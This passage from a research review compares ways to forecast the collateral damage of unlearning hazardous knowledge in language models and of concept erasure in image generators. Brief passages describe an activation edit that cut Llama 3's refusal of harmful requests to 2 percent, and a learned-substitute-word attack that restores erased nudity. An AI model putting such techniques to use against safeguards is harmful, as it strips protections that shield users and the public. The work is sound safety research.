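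Using similarly worded questions as the retain set during unlearning preserved performance on other such questions better than the alternative retain sets did, by an average of 14.7 percentage points with ordinary training and 7.35 with a KL penalty. It also protected the other two groups about as well as their own retain sets did, and sometimes better.

A comparison of languages provides weaker evidence. Dehghanpour Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Amnesia*, translated TOFU into ten languages and taught it to Aya Expanse 8B, a multilingual model. They unlearned two of the invented authors in one language at a time and measured how far the forgetting spread to the other nine. It spread more between languages with similar grammar. Grammatical distance correlated at 0.35 to 0.40 with the share of their original probability that the forgotten answers kept, so it explained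 at most 16 percent of the variation. Differences in the languages' sounds predicted the spread less well.

Korean and Hindi are about equally far from English by this measure. Yet when the researchers unlearned in English with one of their three methods, the targeted answers kept 24 percent of their original probability in Korean and 81 percent in Hindi. The study also provides little evidence about sentence form within a language, because it compares whole languages. It mainly measures how well the same facts are forgotten in translation, an effect a developer would usually want.

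### The target's name

Maharjan and Liu (2026) tested in *ShadowBench* whether unlearning removes knowledge about a person or mainly changes the model's response to the person's name. They trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3 8B to forget Elon Musk, using gradient ascent, NPO and a method that also trains on retained text. They then asked multiple-choice questions that described Musk by one fact, without naming him, and asked for another. They used only questions that the original model had answered correctly after working out who the person was.

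The unlearned Qwen models still answered 58 to 69 percent of these questions correctly, and Musk's name appeared in their written reasoning about 90 percent of the time. The unlearned Llama models answered 35 to 40 percent correctly, but they had lost much of their other knowledge. The unlearned Qwen models correctly answered 74 to 77 percent of the questions about neighbouring people that the original models could answer, and the unlearned Llama models answered 37 to 52 percent.

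Names mattered less for obscure people. After NPO, the models never named these people in their reasoning but still correctly answered 60 to 90 percent of the questions that left out their names. Maharjan and Liu suggest that the models had linked these people's attributes directly to each other.

If an edit mainly affects the response to a name, a question may fail because it contains that name, as happened with the word "Challenger" in Peleg and colleagues' experiment. This could make co-occurrence look like a better predictor than it is. A question about SpaceX is more likely to mention Musk than a question about volcanoes is, and SpaceX also appears with Musk more often in the training data. A fair test would keep the target's name out of the questions as well as the answers.

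### Forecasting from earlier runs

A developer who has already edited a model many times may be able to forecast damage without measuring how topics are related. The evidence comes from Jin and Ren's 2024 fine-tuning experiments, so it may not apply to unlearning. Their approximation, which multiplies document scores by task scores, is

forgetting of document j after task i ≈ Σₖ αᵢₖ βⱼₖ

With only one term in the sum, β is the document's fragility and α is the strength of the task's effect. Every task then damages the documents in the same order, so co-occurrence with the task cannot improve the ranking. With more terms, the order can differ between tasks. The three-term approximation explained more than 88 percent of the variation for two older model families, Pythia and MPT, but about 75 percent for OLMo 7B and 65 percent for OLMo 2. If this trend continues in more capable models, general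 fragility may be less useful for predicting which documents they forget.

In one test, Jin and Ren used 30 measured examples to forecast which questions OLMo 7B would stop answering correctly. They scored the forecasts by F1, which is high only when the forecasts include most of the failures and few false alarms.

| Forecast | F1 |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 6.4 |
| Network comparing text embeddings | 55.5 |
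| Example's fragility plus task's strength | 55.8 |
| Products of several scores, as in the formula | 58.2 |

A forecast using only fragility and strength was almost as accurate as the best one. When Jin and Ren retrained the model on documents they had forecast it would forget, it usually forgot less than when they chose documents at random. Choosing documents by gradient similarity gave no such improvement.

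*What Will My Model Forget?* separates how easily a model forgets an example in general from the effect of a particular update, as a test of co-occurrence should. Its forecasting method starts with the log-odds that the model forgets the example, estimated from previous updates, and predicts only how a particular update will shift them.

Forecasting from earlier runs still requires part of the new run, because someone has to measure the first 30 examples on the changed model. Jin and Ren also tried measuring them after only a tenth of the fine-tuning steps. A developer could do the same with unlearning and abandon the run if the forecast looked bad. Dolgova and Stich's single trial step would take even less computation.

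The table compares these predictors with gradient similarity, which did best in the test on the Enron emails. The results come from different models and measures, so the table is not a ranking.

| Predictor | What it requires | Best result | Main confounder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus co-occurrence | The training corpus or a similar one | No direct test, but teaching facts in shared paragraphs made unlearning less selective | Frequency and similarity of meaning |
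| Embedding distance | The texts and an embedding model | Spearman correlation of 0.60 for UNDIAL on Llama | Similar texts also tend to share words and documents |
| All 80 text features | The texts, an embedding model and about 90 earlier runs | R² of 0.89 on a new subject for UNDIAL on Qwen | Fragile topics that appear in both training and test pairs |
| Popularity of the target | Page views or corpus counts | Retained facts scored 0.41 after gradient ascent on popular facts and 0.87 after rare ones | More thorough forgetting of the popular facts |
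| Sentence form | The wording of the forgotten and retained questions | Largest loss of three groups under all four methods | Similar questions ask for the same kind of fact |
| Gradient similarity | The model and its gradients | Correlation of 0.73 on the Enron records | The length of each record's own gradient |
| Earlier runs | A grid of past results and a brief test of the new run | F1 of 58.2 against 6.4 for guessing, in fine-tuning only | Some examples are fragile whatever the task |

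## What is lost when hazardous knowledge is unlearned

Researchers have tested most of these predictors on Wikipedia passages, invented authors and famous people. Dangerous biology is the reason for making these forecasts, and the most detailed data on the damage there comes from RippleBench-Bio, a set of 352,961 questions that Rinberg and colleagues published in December 2025. It shows how far the losses spread, but it arranges topics by embedding search, so it doesn't show whether co-occurrence would have predicted them.

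### The WMDP questions

RippleBench-Bio starts from the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP, the hazardous-knowledge benchmark from Li and colleagues. Experts wrote the questions to cover knowledge that is harmless in itself but close to what a weapon-maker would need. They cover six areas, including bioterrorism, dual-use virology and the viruses that scientists use to carry genes into cells. One question is which of these viruses works in both dividing and non-dividing cells. This is ordinary knowledge for a gene therapist, so some of what a developer removes on purpose is routine medicine.

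Some WMDP questions test little biology. *Deep Ignorance* reports that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent, compared with 25 for random guessing. Three language models shown only the answer options all chose correctly on the same 405 questions, leaving 868 for a stricter version of the test. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 89 percent on the guessable questions and 65 percent on the others. An unlearned model that scores lower on WMDP may therefore have lost some skill at ruling out implausible answers as well as some facts.

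### How far the damage spreads

Rinberg and colleagues used a language model to name the topic of each WMDP question. A question about how anthrax toxin forms, for example, was labeled *Bacillus anthracis*, the bacterium that causes anthrax. For each topic, they searched English Wikipedia for the 1,000 articles with the most similar embeddings and used each article's rank as its distance from the topic. Sampling every fifth rank gave them 70,706 articles. One language model listed the facts in each article, and another turned those facts into about five multiple-choice questions per article.

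They put the questions to Llama 3 8B Instruct and to eight copies of it that other researchers had already unlearned, each with a different method. Besides RMU, the methods included:

- **GradDiff**, which raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set.
- **TAR**, which also trains the model to withstand later attempts to restore the knowledge.
- **ELM**, which trains the model to imitate one that does not know the subject.
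- **Circuit breaking**, which makes the activations on hazardous text perpendicular to what they were before.

The original model's accuracy was high at every distance. All eight unlearned models did worse at rank 1, where GradDiff and TAR reduced accuracy by more than 25 percent. Circuit breaking and a variant of RMU did less harm. Accuracy generally recovered with distance, smoothly for ELM, but some loss remained past rank 50. GradDiff and TAR caused large losses at every distance.

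Among the neighbours of influenza B virus, for example, avian influenza and viral pneumonia rank between 10 and 50, the rhinoviruses that cause colds between 50 and 100, and herd immunity and DNA sequencing between 250 and 500. Articles past rank 500 are unrelated, such as one on the database software Berkeley DB. Losses just past rank 50 could therefore affect knowledge of the common cold. Losses past rank 500 are mostly damage that no measure of association with influenza could explain.

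Methods that did more harm near the target also tended to do more harm at ranks 50 and 500, so a ranking of methods by collateral damage partly reflects how strongly each one was applied. Rinberg and colleagues also tested eight checkpoints from each run. Accuracy fell steadily under RMU, but under ELM and GradDiff it fell and then partly recovered. A forecast based on the first few steps of a run could therefore overstate the final damage and lead a developer to abandon an edit that would have ended well.

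The unlearned models did much better on the rank 1 questions than on WMDP itself. Rinberg and colleagues take this as a sign that the methods suppress particular examples and leave the underlying concepts mostly intact. Difficulty could explain part of the gap, because experts wrote the WMDP questions and a language model wrote the rank 1 questions from encyclopedia articles. Comparing how far accuracy fell from the original model's on each set would be fairer than comparing the final scores.

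### What a rank measures

How closely an article at a given rank relates to the topic depends on how many articles Wikipedia has on that topic. Rinberg and colleagues point out that an article at rank 400 for influenza may still be closely related, while articles for the Hadza people of Tanzania may be off topic by rank 50. Each point on the damage curve therefore averages over articles closely related to one topic and articles barely related to another, which would make the damage look more gradual than it is.

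The search also returns results for the wrong meaning of a term. Of the seven nearest results for Agent Orange, only one, on the US military's "rainbow herbicides", concerns the chemical. The others include the album of the same name, a food dye, the blood orange, the word "orange" and the colour. For a question about aerosol science, the results included a list of academic databases and a medieval Indian dynasty. The researchers found surprising matches like these last two in fewer than 1 percent of the cases they checked.

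A more serious problem is that one article can appear at several distances. If all 1,273 questions had different topics, the sampled ranks would provide about 255,000 places for 70,706 articles, an average of 3.6 each. Rinberg and colleagues count an article's loss at every distance where it appears. But the unlearning run targeted all the hazardous topics together, so the loss counted for an article at rank 500 for anthrax may have occurred because the same article is at rank 5 for smallpox.

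Suppose that articles within 50 ranks of any hazardous topic lose 20 points and all others lose 2. If a third of the articles at rank 500 for one topic are also within 50 ranks of another, the curve will show an average loss of 8 points at rank 500. Some of the apparent long-range damage may therefore be short-range damage counted at the wrong rank. Using each article's smallest rank across all topics would fix this. The researchers mention this option but preferred a simpler method.

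Although they warn that unlearning may confuse concepts that merely co-occur, they did not count co-occurrences. A reanalysis could fit the loss on each article y as

loss(y) = a + b₁ · similarity(y) + b₂ · log f(y) + b₃ · accuracy(y) + b₄ · P(hazard | y)

The term similarity(y) is the article's embedding similarity to the nearest hazardous topic, and accuracy(y) is the original model's score. The term f(y) is the number of corpus documents that mention the article's subject, and P(hazard | y) is the share of those documents that also mention a hazardous topic. If b₄ is clearly above zero, co-occurrence adds information that the other predictors lack.

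With five questions per article, each accuracy score moves in steps of 20 points, so individual losses are very noisy. But by the earlier formula for sample size, 70,706 independent articles would be enough to detect a correlation of about 0.01. Almost any real effect would therefore be statistically significant, and the useful result would be the size of the effect. Llama 3's training data is not public, so the co-occurrence counts would have to come from another web corpus.

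### Anthrax, worked by hand

For the 2001 anthrax attacks, in which someone mailed anthrax spores to politicians and journalists in the United States, the search returned articles on anthrax weaponization, Bruce Ivins, *Bacillus anthracis* and the 2003 ricin letters, in that order. Ivins, the army scientist whom the FBI blamed for the attacks, is a first-order associate because articles about the attacks discuss him. The ricin letters are a second-order neighbour because they are a similar event. Embeddings of whole pages evidently pick up both kinds of association, so the damage curves cannot show which kind matters more.

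A hand-made list can separate them. Suppose a developer wants to remove knowledge of anthrax, a word that occurs in 400 of a million documents. The counts in the table below are invented, and the last two columns are judgements.

| Neighbour | Documents | Shared with anthrax | PMI | Similar contexts to anthrax | Would a clinician miss it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bruce Ivins | 12 | 12 | 11.3 bits | No | No |
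| The 2001 attacks | 50 | 48 | 11.2 bits | No | Hardly |
| Eschar, the black scab of skin anthrax | 30 | 9 | 9.6 bits | No | Yes |
| Ciprofloxacin, an antibiotic | 250 | 40 | 8.6 bits | No | Yes |
| *Bacillus cereus*, a related microbe that causes food poisoning | 150 | 6 | 6.6 bits | Yes | Yes |

PMI ranks the scientist and the attacks highest, but losing knowledge of them would matter more to a historian than to a doctor. A doctor needs to recognise the scab, choose the antibiotic and know that a laboratory report of *Bacillus cereus* is usually no cause for alarm. Second-order similarity would flag *B. cereus* but miss the antibiotic. Whichever measure the developer uses, they still have to weight the list by how much each loss would matter.

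The example also shows that a model could retain general knowledge of a topic but lose how it connects to the hazard. If the developer deleted every document that mentions anthrax, 210 of the 250 documents on ciprofloxacin would remain. A retrained model would still know that the drug treats urinary infections, but it might not know that it treats anthrax. Five general questions about ciprofloxacin would probably miss this gap, which a clinician would notice in an anthrax outbreak.

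No study has tested these two lists on anthrax, but Peleg and colleagues have comparable results for the *Challenger* disaster. They asked a small Llama model about other facts about the shuttle (such as the year of its first flight), closely related topics, and unrelated things with the same name (such as the depth of the Challenger Deep in the Pacific). The table gives the percentage of questions the model answered correctly.

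| Questions | Original model | After RMU | After GradDiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other facts about the shuttle | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Closely related topics | 36 | 38 | 14 |
| Unrelated, but with a word from the forgotten topic | 70 | 56 | 42 |

When the shuttle disaster was unlearned, RMU damaged other knowledge attached to the shuttle's name and spared similar topics, while GradDiff damaged everything. If unlearning anthrax followed the RMU pattern, the model would fail a question about treating anthrax but still answer one about *Bacillus cereus*, so first-order association would be the better predictor of damage. This evidence is thin. The scores move in steps of a few points, so the groups of questions are probably small, and the other facts about the shuttle are also very close to the disaster in meaning.

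The same study gives some reason to think a good forecast would be useful. When Peleg and colleagues trained with a richer set of questions, including retained ones close to the forgotten topic, GradDiff's average on held-out retained questions rose from 24 to 45 percent, compared with 51 percent for the original model.

### Refusals, truthfulness and fluency

A developer also wants the edited model to keep its good habits, such as refusing harmful requests and answering truthfully. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Forgetting*, measured several of these behaviours after unlearning the biology and cybersecurity parts of WMDP. Their method is a variant of RMU. On hazardous text, it moves the activations at one layer towards

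original activation + c · λ

where λ is a direction of length 1 and c sets the size of the push. They tried random directions, as in RMU, and directions that represent a concept. To find a concept's direction, they trained a simple classifier to separate the activations of two sets of prompts, such as harmful and harmless requests. All the figures in the table are percentages.

| Behaviour | Model | Before | Random direction | Concept direction |
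|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the true answer on TruthfulQA | Mistral 7B | 28.2 | 28.6 | 34.1 |
| Refusing harmless requests | Llama 3 8B | 3.8 | 4.8 | 100.0 |
| Recognising a positive film review | Mistral 7B | 89.8 | 6.1 | 36.0 |
| Naming a country's capital without being told the task | Zephyr 7B | 24.6 | 11.2 | 69.0 |

With a random direction, truthfulness and refusals hardly changed. Dang and colleagues explain this with a bound on the cosine between a random direction u and a concept direction λ when activations have d entries:

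P(|u · λ| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − 2 · exp(−(d − 1)ε² / 2)

With 4,096 entries, the chance that the cosine between a random push and the refusal direction is within 0.05 of zero is at least 98.8 percent. A random push is therefore unlikely to move the model far towards refusal or any other single concept.

Unlearning can still damage unrelated abilities. After one run with a random direction, Mistral answered neither "positive" nor "negative" for 93 percent of the positive reviews. In a separate run with the same kind of target, it labelled 94 percent of the negative reviews correctly. It scored 51 percent on MMLU, a broad exam, after the first run and 56 percent after the second, so two edits aimed at the same knowledge did different amounts of harm. The gibberish answers in the study of knowledge holes show that RMU can also damage fluency.

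The concept directions had much larger effects. Pushing towards refusal made Llama 3 refuse every harmless request in the test, while its MMLU score fell by only about one point. A related method subtracts the refusal component from the activations on hazardous text:

original activation − c · (original activation · λ) λ

After this edit, Llama 3 refused only 2 percent of harmful requests, down from 98 percent. A developer who checked only WMDP and MMLU could release a model that had lost some dangerous knowledge but also refused almost no harmful requests.

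These results are a problem for forecasts based on co-occurrence. The forget set and training corpus were the same for both directions Dang and colleagues used, so the co-occurrence counts were too, but Llama 3 refused 5 percent of harmless requests after one edit and all of them after the other. The models with graded biology separation led to a similar conclusion about facts.

Some behaviours could still have a co-occurrence profile. Refusals contain stock phrases, and Dang and colleagues detect them by searching for strings such as "As an AI language model". One could count how often these phrases appear with questions about poisons or viruses, using the examples that trained the model as an assistant, since ordinary web text contains few refusals. Sentiment also shows in words such as "dreadful", but truthfulness has no such marker, because a false sentence can use the same words as a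 true one.

*Deep Ignorance* also distinguishes precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of the training documents, from propensities such as toxicity or willingness to comply with harmful requests. The researchers suspect that removing documents works well against such knowledge but poorly against such propensities. To support this, they tested small models that another group had trained on data with toxic and harmful text filtered out. These models resisted fine-tuning attacks only slightly better than unfiltered ones, and were more easily misled by prompts containing examples of harmful answers. If no small set of documents teaches a behaviour, counting how often it appears with a topic is unlikely to show what will damage it.

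### Losses from missing data

Training a model without the hazardous text shows how much neighbouring knowledge is lost when no unlearning procedure is used. Rathi and Radford filtered medicine out of the training data and treated biology as the neighbouring knowledge to preserve. Their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored close to chance on two medical exams. Filtering individual tokens slightly reduced their biology scores and had no effect on other sciences or the humanities. Shilov and colleagues also found losses in neighbouring subjects, with a model trained without biology articles doing worse on medicine and chemistry.

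*Deep Ignorance* applied filtering to the WMDP material itself, in models with 6.9 billion parameters. Its filter relies on co-occurrence. A language model extracted technical terms from the hazardous papers, and the researchers kept a term only if at least 40 percent of its occurrences in their labelled biology papers were in the hazardous ones. This is a cutoff on P(hazard | term), a conditional probability that a forecast of losses from missing data would also use. The final list had 6,178 terms, and the strictest filter removed every document containing two or more of them, about 8 percent of the main training corpus.

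The list caught 98 percent of the hazardous documents in a mixed test set, but fewer than half of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Even with a classifier as a second check, the pipeline removed an article about a basketball tournament cancelled because of COVID-19 and another about oil prices during the pandemic. It also removed a Wikipedia article on combining antibiotics, which a clinician would want the model to be trained on.

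Despite these mistakes, the models lost little general ability.

| Test | Unfiltered | Strictest filter | Filter with classifier in the final stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, without guessable questions | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| MMLU | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

The differences on the general tests are too small and inconsistent to count as damage. However, when the researchers said that filtering caused no apparent net loss, they were referring to subjects other than biology.

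Removing 8 percent of the training documents barely changed general scores, whereas GradDiff and TAR lowered accuracy even on articles unrelated to the hazard. Most of the damage these two methods do to unrelated topics therefore probably comes from the unlearning procedure. Missing data may account for a larger share of the damage to closely related topics, such as basic virology, but the results so far do not allow an estimate. The filtered models and the RippleBench-Bio models also differ in size and training, and were tested on different questions.

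*Deep Ignorance* also applied circuit breaking to its own unfiltered model, so it can compare filtering with circuit breaking in models of the same design. Both had similarly minor effects on general tests. But when given the abstract of a hazardous biology paper and asked a question that it answered, the filtered models could use the abstract, while the circuit-broken ones often could not. A clinician could therefore make up for a filtered model's ignorance by pasting in a paper, but this would be less reliable with a circuit-broken model because its ability to read the paper is also impaired.

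Filtering can also change behaviour. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model with medical tokens filtered from its data refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in other refusals. The model with whole documents filtered out refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford suggest that a model can learn to refuse by telling familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Co-occurrence between medicine and refusal would not explain the difference between the two filtered models, because both learned to refuse from the same examples.

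Researchers have also filtered the training data for biological models, which learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of text. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that nobody knows how well the DNA model Evo 2 would have performed if its developers had not excluded certain viral genomes. Measuring the effect of that exclusion would require comparing Evo 2 with a version trained on unfiltered data. The study makes this kind of comparison possible for protein models by training models of several sizes with different levels of filtering.

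For language models, the public release from *Deep Ignorance* includes most of what is needed for a direct test: an unfiltered model, filtered models, a circuit-broken model and the unfiltered model's training text. A researcher could test all the models on the RippleBench-Bio questions. The drop in score from the unfiltered model to a filtered one would measure the loss from missing data, and any further drop in the circuit-broken model would roughly measure the damage from circuit-breaking. The researcher could then use co-occurrence counts from the training text to forecast each loss separately.

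The split would be approximate because the filter removed far more text than circuit breaking used as its forget set. These models are also weak. The unfiltered model scores only 45 percent on MMLU, so it would have little accuracy to lose on many of the questions.

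## Image models: concepts that appear together and concepts that look alike

Image generators make it easier to separate concepts that look alike from concepts that appear together. A donkey looks like a horse, while a jockey doesn't but often appears in the same photograph. After a developer erases "horse", anyone can check whether the model's pictures of donkeys or jockeys have got worse. Several research groups have measured the damage to look-alikes. Fewer have studied concepts that appear together, and the evidence from those studies is harder to interpret.

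### People, stars and fresh water

In *Co-occurring Associated Retained Concepts in Diffusion Unlearning*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) erased nudity, Van Gogh's style and the tench (a freshwater fish) from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Some erasure methods also removed much of the model's ability to draw people, stars or fresh water. The researchers call harmless concepts like these CARE. Such concepts tend to appear in pictures of the target concept and should survive its removal.

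The CARE score measures how well a concept survives the edit. The edited model generates pictures from prompts that name the concept, such as "a calm depiction of stars". CLIP, the image-text model that Qu and Xie tested, then compares each picture with the concept's name and with 80 labels for unrelated objects.

CARE score = pictures that CLIP matches best to the concept / all pictures drawn

Human evaluators also counted the pictures that contained the concept, and their counts correlated at 0.905 with the score across targets and methods. The exception was STEREO, the two-stage method described earlier. After it erased nudity, the evaluators could still make out people, but the figures were too degraded for CLIP to recognise. The score is also lenient because the competing labels are unrelated objects, so a vague night sky would probably still match "stars" better than "toaster".

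The table gives the score for ReCARE, the researchers' own method, and for five of the eleven existing methods they compared it with. MACE adjusts the layers where the prompt enters the model, AdvUnlearn trains the model against adversarial prompts, and AGE steers the target towards a related concept.

| Method | "Person" after erasing nudity | "Stars" after erasing Van Gogh | "Freshwater" after erasing tench |
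|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| ESD | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| MACE | 0.95 | 0.05 | not tested |
| AGE | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| STEREO | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| ReCARE | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

Removing nudity does not always remove people. Of the nine existing methods that Kim and colleagues tested on nudity, only AdvUnlearn and STEREO lowered the "person" score below 0.79. But some of the others had erased less than they seemed to. MACE produced no nudity from ordinary prompts, but an attack that learns a substitute word for the erased concept brought it back in 62 percent of pictures. The same attack succeeded in 20 percent of attempts against STEREO and 11 percent against ReCARE.

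Two of the paper's comparisons need correcting. The first is its summary score, which combines resistance to attack, how well pictures match ordinary prompts, and the CARE score. ReCARE comes first for all three targets, but five of the summary scores for nudity do not match the published formula. Recalculating them raises SPM, another existing method, from 0.30 to 0.67, much closer to ReCARE's 0.76.

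The ranking of the methods changes when SigLIP, a similar image-text model, replaces CLIP, although the paper reports that it stays the same. AdvUnlearn moves from second worst to best, with a score of 0.80 compared with 0.47 for the unedited model, and the rank correlation between the two sets of scores is about 0.26. Leaving out the AdvUnlearn score, in case it is a misprint, raises the correlation to about 0.60.

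### How ReCARE chooses what to protect

ReCARE protects a list of words, which it builds from pictures of the target:

1. The original model draws 500 pictures of the target.
2. For each picture, CLIP finds the 50 entries in its vocabulary that match best. The 100 entries that come up most often across all the pictures become candidates.
3. Each candidate gets a distance from the target. For embeddings of length 1, this is √(1 − cos²), where cos is the cosine between the two embeddings. A cosine of 0.9 gives a distance of 0.44, and a cosine of 0.3 gives 0.95.
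4. The procedure sorts the candidates into six clusters. It drops the cluster nearest the target, which contains words such as "naked", and the cluster farthest away, which contains irrelevant words.
5. It then prunes words in the other clusters that still resemble the target, such as "stripped".

This leaves 40 to 70 words. During erasure, ReCARE penalises any change in the model's predictions for prompts that contain them.

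The procedure uses CLIP to match words to pictures and never counts captions, so its list isn't limited to concepts that appear together. CLIP may match a word to a picture because the picture shows that thing or something similar. The list for tench includes "freshwater" and "gill", but also "bass", "perch", "pike" and "walleye", which are other fish listed because they look like a tench or belong to the same subject. ReCARE's success therefore doesn't show which kind of neighbour needed protecting.

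The test scores "person", "stars" and "freshwater", which are all on the lists of concepts that ReCARE trains on, so its high scores also don't show that it protects concepts outside those lists. After erasing nudity, Kim and colleagues scored nine more concepts, including "woman" and "mannequin", but they took these from the list too.

The three pairs are also linked in different ways. Nudity involves people by definition. Stars are probably linked with Van Gogh largely because of one or two famous paintings. Tench live in fresh water. With only one main concept for each target, it is impossible to tell which of these links caused the damage.

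The biggest gap is that Kim and colleagues did not score a control group of concepts that rarely appear with the target, such as bicycles for nudity. Some of the lost ability to draw people could therefore be part of a general decline. STEREO's pictures also matched ordinary prompts less well after the edit, but that measure uses a different scale from the CARE score, so it cannot be subtracted from it.

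The extra concepts give some reason to doubt that co-occurrence explains the pattern. After AdvUnlearn erased nudity, "woman" scored 0.86 and "lady" 0.87, but "person" scored 0.36 and "human" 0.20. Captions of nude pictures probably mention women at least as often as humans, so caption counts probably wouldn't predict this order.

A smaller experiment came closer to using co-occurrence. Kim and colleagues gave STEREO several sets of harmless "anchor" concepts to protect while it erased nudity. For one set, they asked GPT-5 to list harmless concepts that often occur with nudity, such as beaches, saunas and yoga. They then prompted the model for "a person" and used an object detector to check whether the images contained people.

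| Anchors | Pictures with a detectable person |
|---|---|
| ImageNet class names | 44% |
| "Person" | 64% |
| GPT-5's co-occurring concepts | 68% |
| 3,000 common English words | 71% |
| "Figure" | 92% |

GPT-5's list did no better than a list of common words. Protecting the word "person" preserved people less well than protecting "figure", so the choice of word may matter even when the concept is right. The experiment did not test whether the model could still generate beaches and saunas, which would have been a more direct test of co-occurrence.

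### Measuring overlap between look-alikes

The most detailed study of look-alikes is *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, by Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026). They argue that erasing a concept thoroughly must disturb others whose activations overlap with its own. For each concept, they define a region containing the activations, at one layer and one denoising step, of all the prompts that make the model draw it. They then widen every region by a small radius. The overlap coefficient, κ, is

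κ = volume of the target's region that other concepts' regions also cover / total volume of the target's region

If κ is 0, the target shares no space with anything else. If it is 1, other concepts cover its whole region.

Nobody can calculate such volumes directly, because the activations have too many dimensions. The researchers instead put each concept's name into the same 50 prompts and recorded the activations. They set the radius to the median distance between pairs of the target's activations. They then estimated κ as the share of the target's activations that lie within that radius of any neighbouring concept's activation.

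The estimate is 0.81 for "horse" but only 0.27 for "castle", which has almost as many neighbours. "Mare" covers 78 percent of the horse activations, "pony" 72 percent, "donkey" 41 percent and "mule" 22 percent. "Fortress", "palace" and the other neighbours of "castle" each cover between 5 and 12 percent of the castle activations.

A developer could calculate the estimate before erasing anything. Its value depends on the denoising step at which it is calculated. For "castle", it is 0.77 at the tenth of the 50 steps and 0.27 at the twenty-fifth, though the order of the concepts changes much less. A caption count can't reproduce this difference, because the captions are the same at every step.

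### The lower bound on damage

From the overlap, Wang and colleagues derive a minimum for the damage:

γ ≥ κ(1 − ε) / L

Here γ is the average distance the edit moves the activations of prompts about other concepts. The error ε is the highest probability, over all prompts, that the edited model still draws the target. The constant L limits how quickly the probability of drawing a concept can change as activations move.

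The proof has three steps:

1. Before the edit, a prompt in the horse region produces a horse. Afterwards, it does so with probability ε at most. The probability has fallen by at least 1 − ε, so the activation must have moved by at least (1 − ε)/L.
2. A share κ of the horse region also belongs to other concepts. The edit must move the activations there too.
3. If at least a share κ of the prompts about other concepts fall in this shared space, the average movement over all those prompts is at least κ(1 − ε)/L.

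In one set of measurements, the researchers estimated L at 0.174. If the error is 5 percent, every horse activation must move by at least 0.95/0.174, or about 5.5. The bound on average movement for other concepts is about 4.4 (0.81 × 5.5) when the target is "horse" and about 1.5 when it is "castle".

In the first step, Wang and colleagues assume that L exists and stays the same after the edit. They checked the smoothness of the unedited model by varying prompts and found no violations. They also assume that the minimum movement applies throughout the widened region, including points that belong only to a pony or a donkey. The second assumption is less obvious, because a prompt that never produced a horse does not need to change.

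The third step has a more serious problem: κ is a share of the horse region, but the proof treats it as a share of the prompts about everything else. The study's main vocabulary has 65 concepts, so erasing "horse" leaves 64, of which seven count as neighbours. If only those seven overlap substantially with "horse", as the researchers argue, then at most 7/64, or 11 percent, of prompts spread evenly over the other concepts can fall in the shared space, but the proof requires 81 percent. The bound is more believable if γ is an average over neighbours alone, though it would still require most prompts about neighbours such as mules and zebras to fall in the horse region.

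Even a valid bound would apply only to activations. The activation for a donkey could change a lot and the model could still generate a donkey, so only experiments can show whether overlap predicts that the model will lose the ability to generate donkeys.

### Thirteen erasure methods

Wang and colleagues erased "dog", "bear", "horse", "cat" and "castle" from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with thirteen methods, though one could not handle "castle". They used CLIP to identify what each picture showed. For each neighbour, they divided the share of correct pictures after the edit by the share before it, then averaged these ratios to get neighbour preservation. They calculated the same figure for unrelated controls such as a cactus, a jellyfish and a melon. The study of people, stars and fresh water has no such control group.

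The table gives average percentages over the five targets. UCE edits the prompt layers with a direct formula instead of training, and SEOT changes the prompt's embedding while the model generates the image. TRUST and CPE are designed to leave other concepts intact.

| Method | Pictures without the target when the prompt names it | Neighbour preservation | Control preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 80.6 | 88.6 | 99.3 |
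| SEOT | 82.6 | 85.1 | 98.7 |
| TRUST | 94.2 | 76.4 | 98.0 |
| CPE | 99.6 | 71.9 | 99.6 |
| AdvUnlearn | 98.5 | 71.5 | 99.4 |
| STEREO | 99.8 | 18.0 | 70.8 |

Erasing a concept damaged look-alikes much more than unrelated concepts. Preservation of unrelated control concepts stayed above 85 percent for every method except STEREO, while preservation of look-alike neighbours ranged from 18 to 89 percent. No method averaged both above 90 percent on erasure and above 80 percent on neighbour preservation.

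STEREO gives the clearest evidence that overlap matters. Its neighbour preservation fell steadily as overlap rose:

| Target | Estimated overlap | Neighbour preservation after STEREO |
|---|---|---|
| Castle | 0.27 | 31.96% |
| Cat | 0.77 | 27.60% |
| Horse | 0.81 | 14.71% |
| Bear | 0.82 | 13.75% |
| Dog | 0.89 | 1.81% |

Other methods do not follow this order. ESD's neighbour preservation was 93.5 percent for "dog", the target with the most overlap, and 83.0 percent for "castle", the one with the least, possibly in part because it erased dogs less thoroughly than castles. The researchers later added "snake", "fish", "tree", "butterfly" and "car", with overlaps from 0.37 to 0.83, and tested four methods on them. Across all ten targets, the rank correlation between overlap and neighbour preservation is −0.81 for STEREO and −0.15 for ESD, which suggests that overlap matters most when an edit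 is aggressive.

STEREO also did far more damage than overlap alone would require, and the choice of method made more difference here than the choice of target. STEREO preserved only 32 percent for the neighbours of "castle", while AdvUnlearn preserved 83 percent and SEOT 98 percent, and those two methods also erased castles well.

For a developer, the bigger limitation is that κ gives only one number for each target. A developer can use it to predict that erasing "dog" is riskier than erasing "castle", but not to rank the neighbours of "dog" by risk. The coverage figures for "mare", "donkey" and "mule" could be used to rank those three concepts. Wang and colleagues report only the average damage over the neighbours, so nobody yet knows whether erasure damaged "mare" more than "mule".

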